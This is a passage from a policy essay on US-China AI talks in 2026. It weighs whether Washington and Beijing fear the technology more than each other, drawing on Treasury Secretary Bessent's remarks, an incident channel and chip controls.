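The timing of the talks supports a second interpretation. Officials showed little interest in a dialogue until the appearance of Mythos, a model that could break into banks, and then they arranged one within six weeks. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank in Beijing, cites Mythos to show why managing AI has become a global problem, and warns that a loss of control could spread to nuclear, biological and financial security. The essay in *Qiushi* that warned of an intelligence explosion appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

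But the fear that led Bessent to negotiate was mainly of criminals and terrorists with powerful software. Cooperating against these third parties is closer to replacing one enemy with another than to sharing a fear of the technology itself. Trump and Xi agreed to the same channel without agreeing on what the danger is. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports, while Xi has stressed human control.

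Fear of the rival has also persisted. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (headline of Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Xiao finds that concern about safety and mistrust of the other country have grown together. This is not surprising, because a more capable model is more frightening in anyone's hands, and especially in a rival's.

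An actual accident would be the best test of whether the two governments fear AI more than they fear each other. If a Chinese model damaged American hospitals and Washington first asked Beijing for help stopping it, fear of the technology would have prevailed, at least briefly. New sanctions within hours would be strong evidence that it had not. Without an accident, either government could show that it feared the technology more by giving the other something useful for defense, such as early notice of a dangerous software flaw.

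### Bargaining around the lead

The remaining possibility is that both governments bargain over AI while still treating it as a matter of survival. On the American side, Bessent's words and actions are evidence of this. On September 8, two weeks before Xi's visit, he said that if China were to pull away on AI, "nothing else would matter". ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. Bessent, a senior official, was using the language of Aschenbrenner's essay, and less than two weeks later he was negotiating the incident channel.

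Bessent's explanation is that competition over AI is separate from rules on its military use. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. But he said "there's nothing to do with competition" in a rule requiring human involvement before a major military operation.

He is right if the rule is as undemanding as it sounds. A government loses nothing by promising that a person will make the decision to go to war. A stricter rule would affect competition a great deal, because armed forces want AI partly for its speed, and requiring a person to check every target would slow down whichever side obeyed. The two countries probably found the rule easy to agree on because it avoids the areas where they compete. The incident channel and the nuclear statement avoid those areas too, and none of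 the three measures makes either country's next model less capable.

Americans who want to negotiate from strength could also argue that the US lead makes the talks possible, since China would have less reason to listen to a country it had already overtaken. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese state media and analysts who gave the opposite explanation, that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each side can thus tell its public that the other agreed to talk out of weakness, which makes it easier for both to attend. Neither has to say who is ahead while they discuss only alerts and test methods. The conflicting accounts would become a problem if the talks moved on to limits on training, where overconfidence on both sides could eliminate the narrow range of terms that both would accept.

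There are reasons to doubt that either government really thinks survival is at stake. Bessent was speaking at an event held by Breitbart, a conservative news outlet. Trump has used similar warnings mostly against people who want to restrict data centers or slow AI down, and state legislators have kept proposing such restrictions at a record pace. The claim was therefore aimed at least partly at Americans, and not all of them were persuaded. There is less evidence that China sees AI as a matter of survival, since its officials talk more about self-reliance and human control than about a race they must win to survive.

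This interpretation still fits American conduct best of the three, if it is narrowed to the claim that Washington will not trade away its lead in AI but bargains over whatever does not affect that lead. This also explains why the chip controls and the summit could take place in the same week. It is harder to say what China would refuse to trade, because the United States has offered China little.

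The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's prediction that more advanced AI will require the two countries to cooperate on new risks. An early opportunity will come in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. Tariff cuts and the trade truce will be up for discussion. If Trump also offered the most advanced chips in exchange for more purchases of soybeans and coal, it would be very hard to argue that his government treats leadership in AI as a matter of survival. Offering those chips in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centers would be more ambiguous, because a government that feared for its survival might want such inspections.
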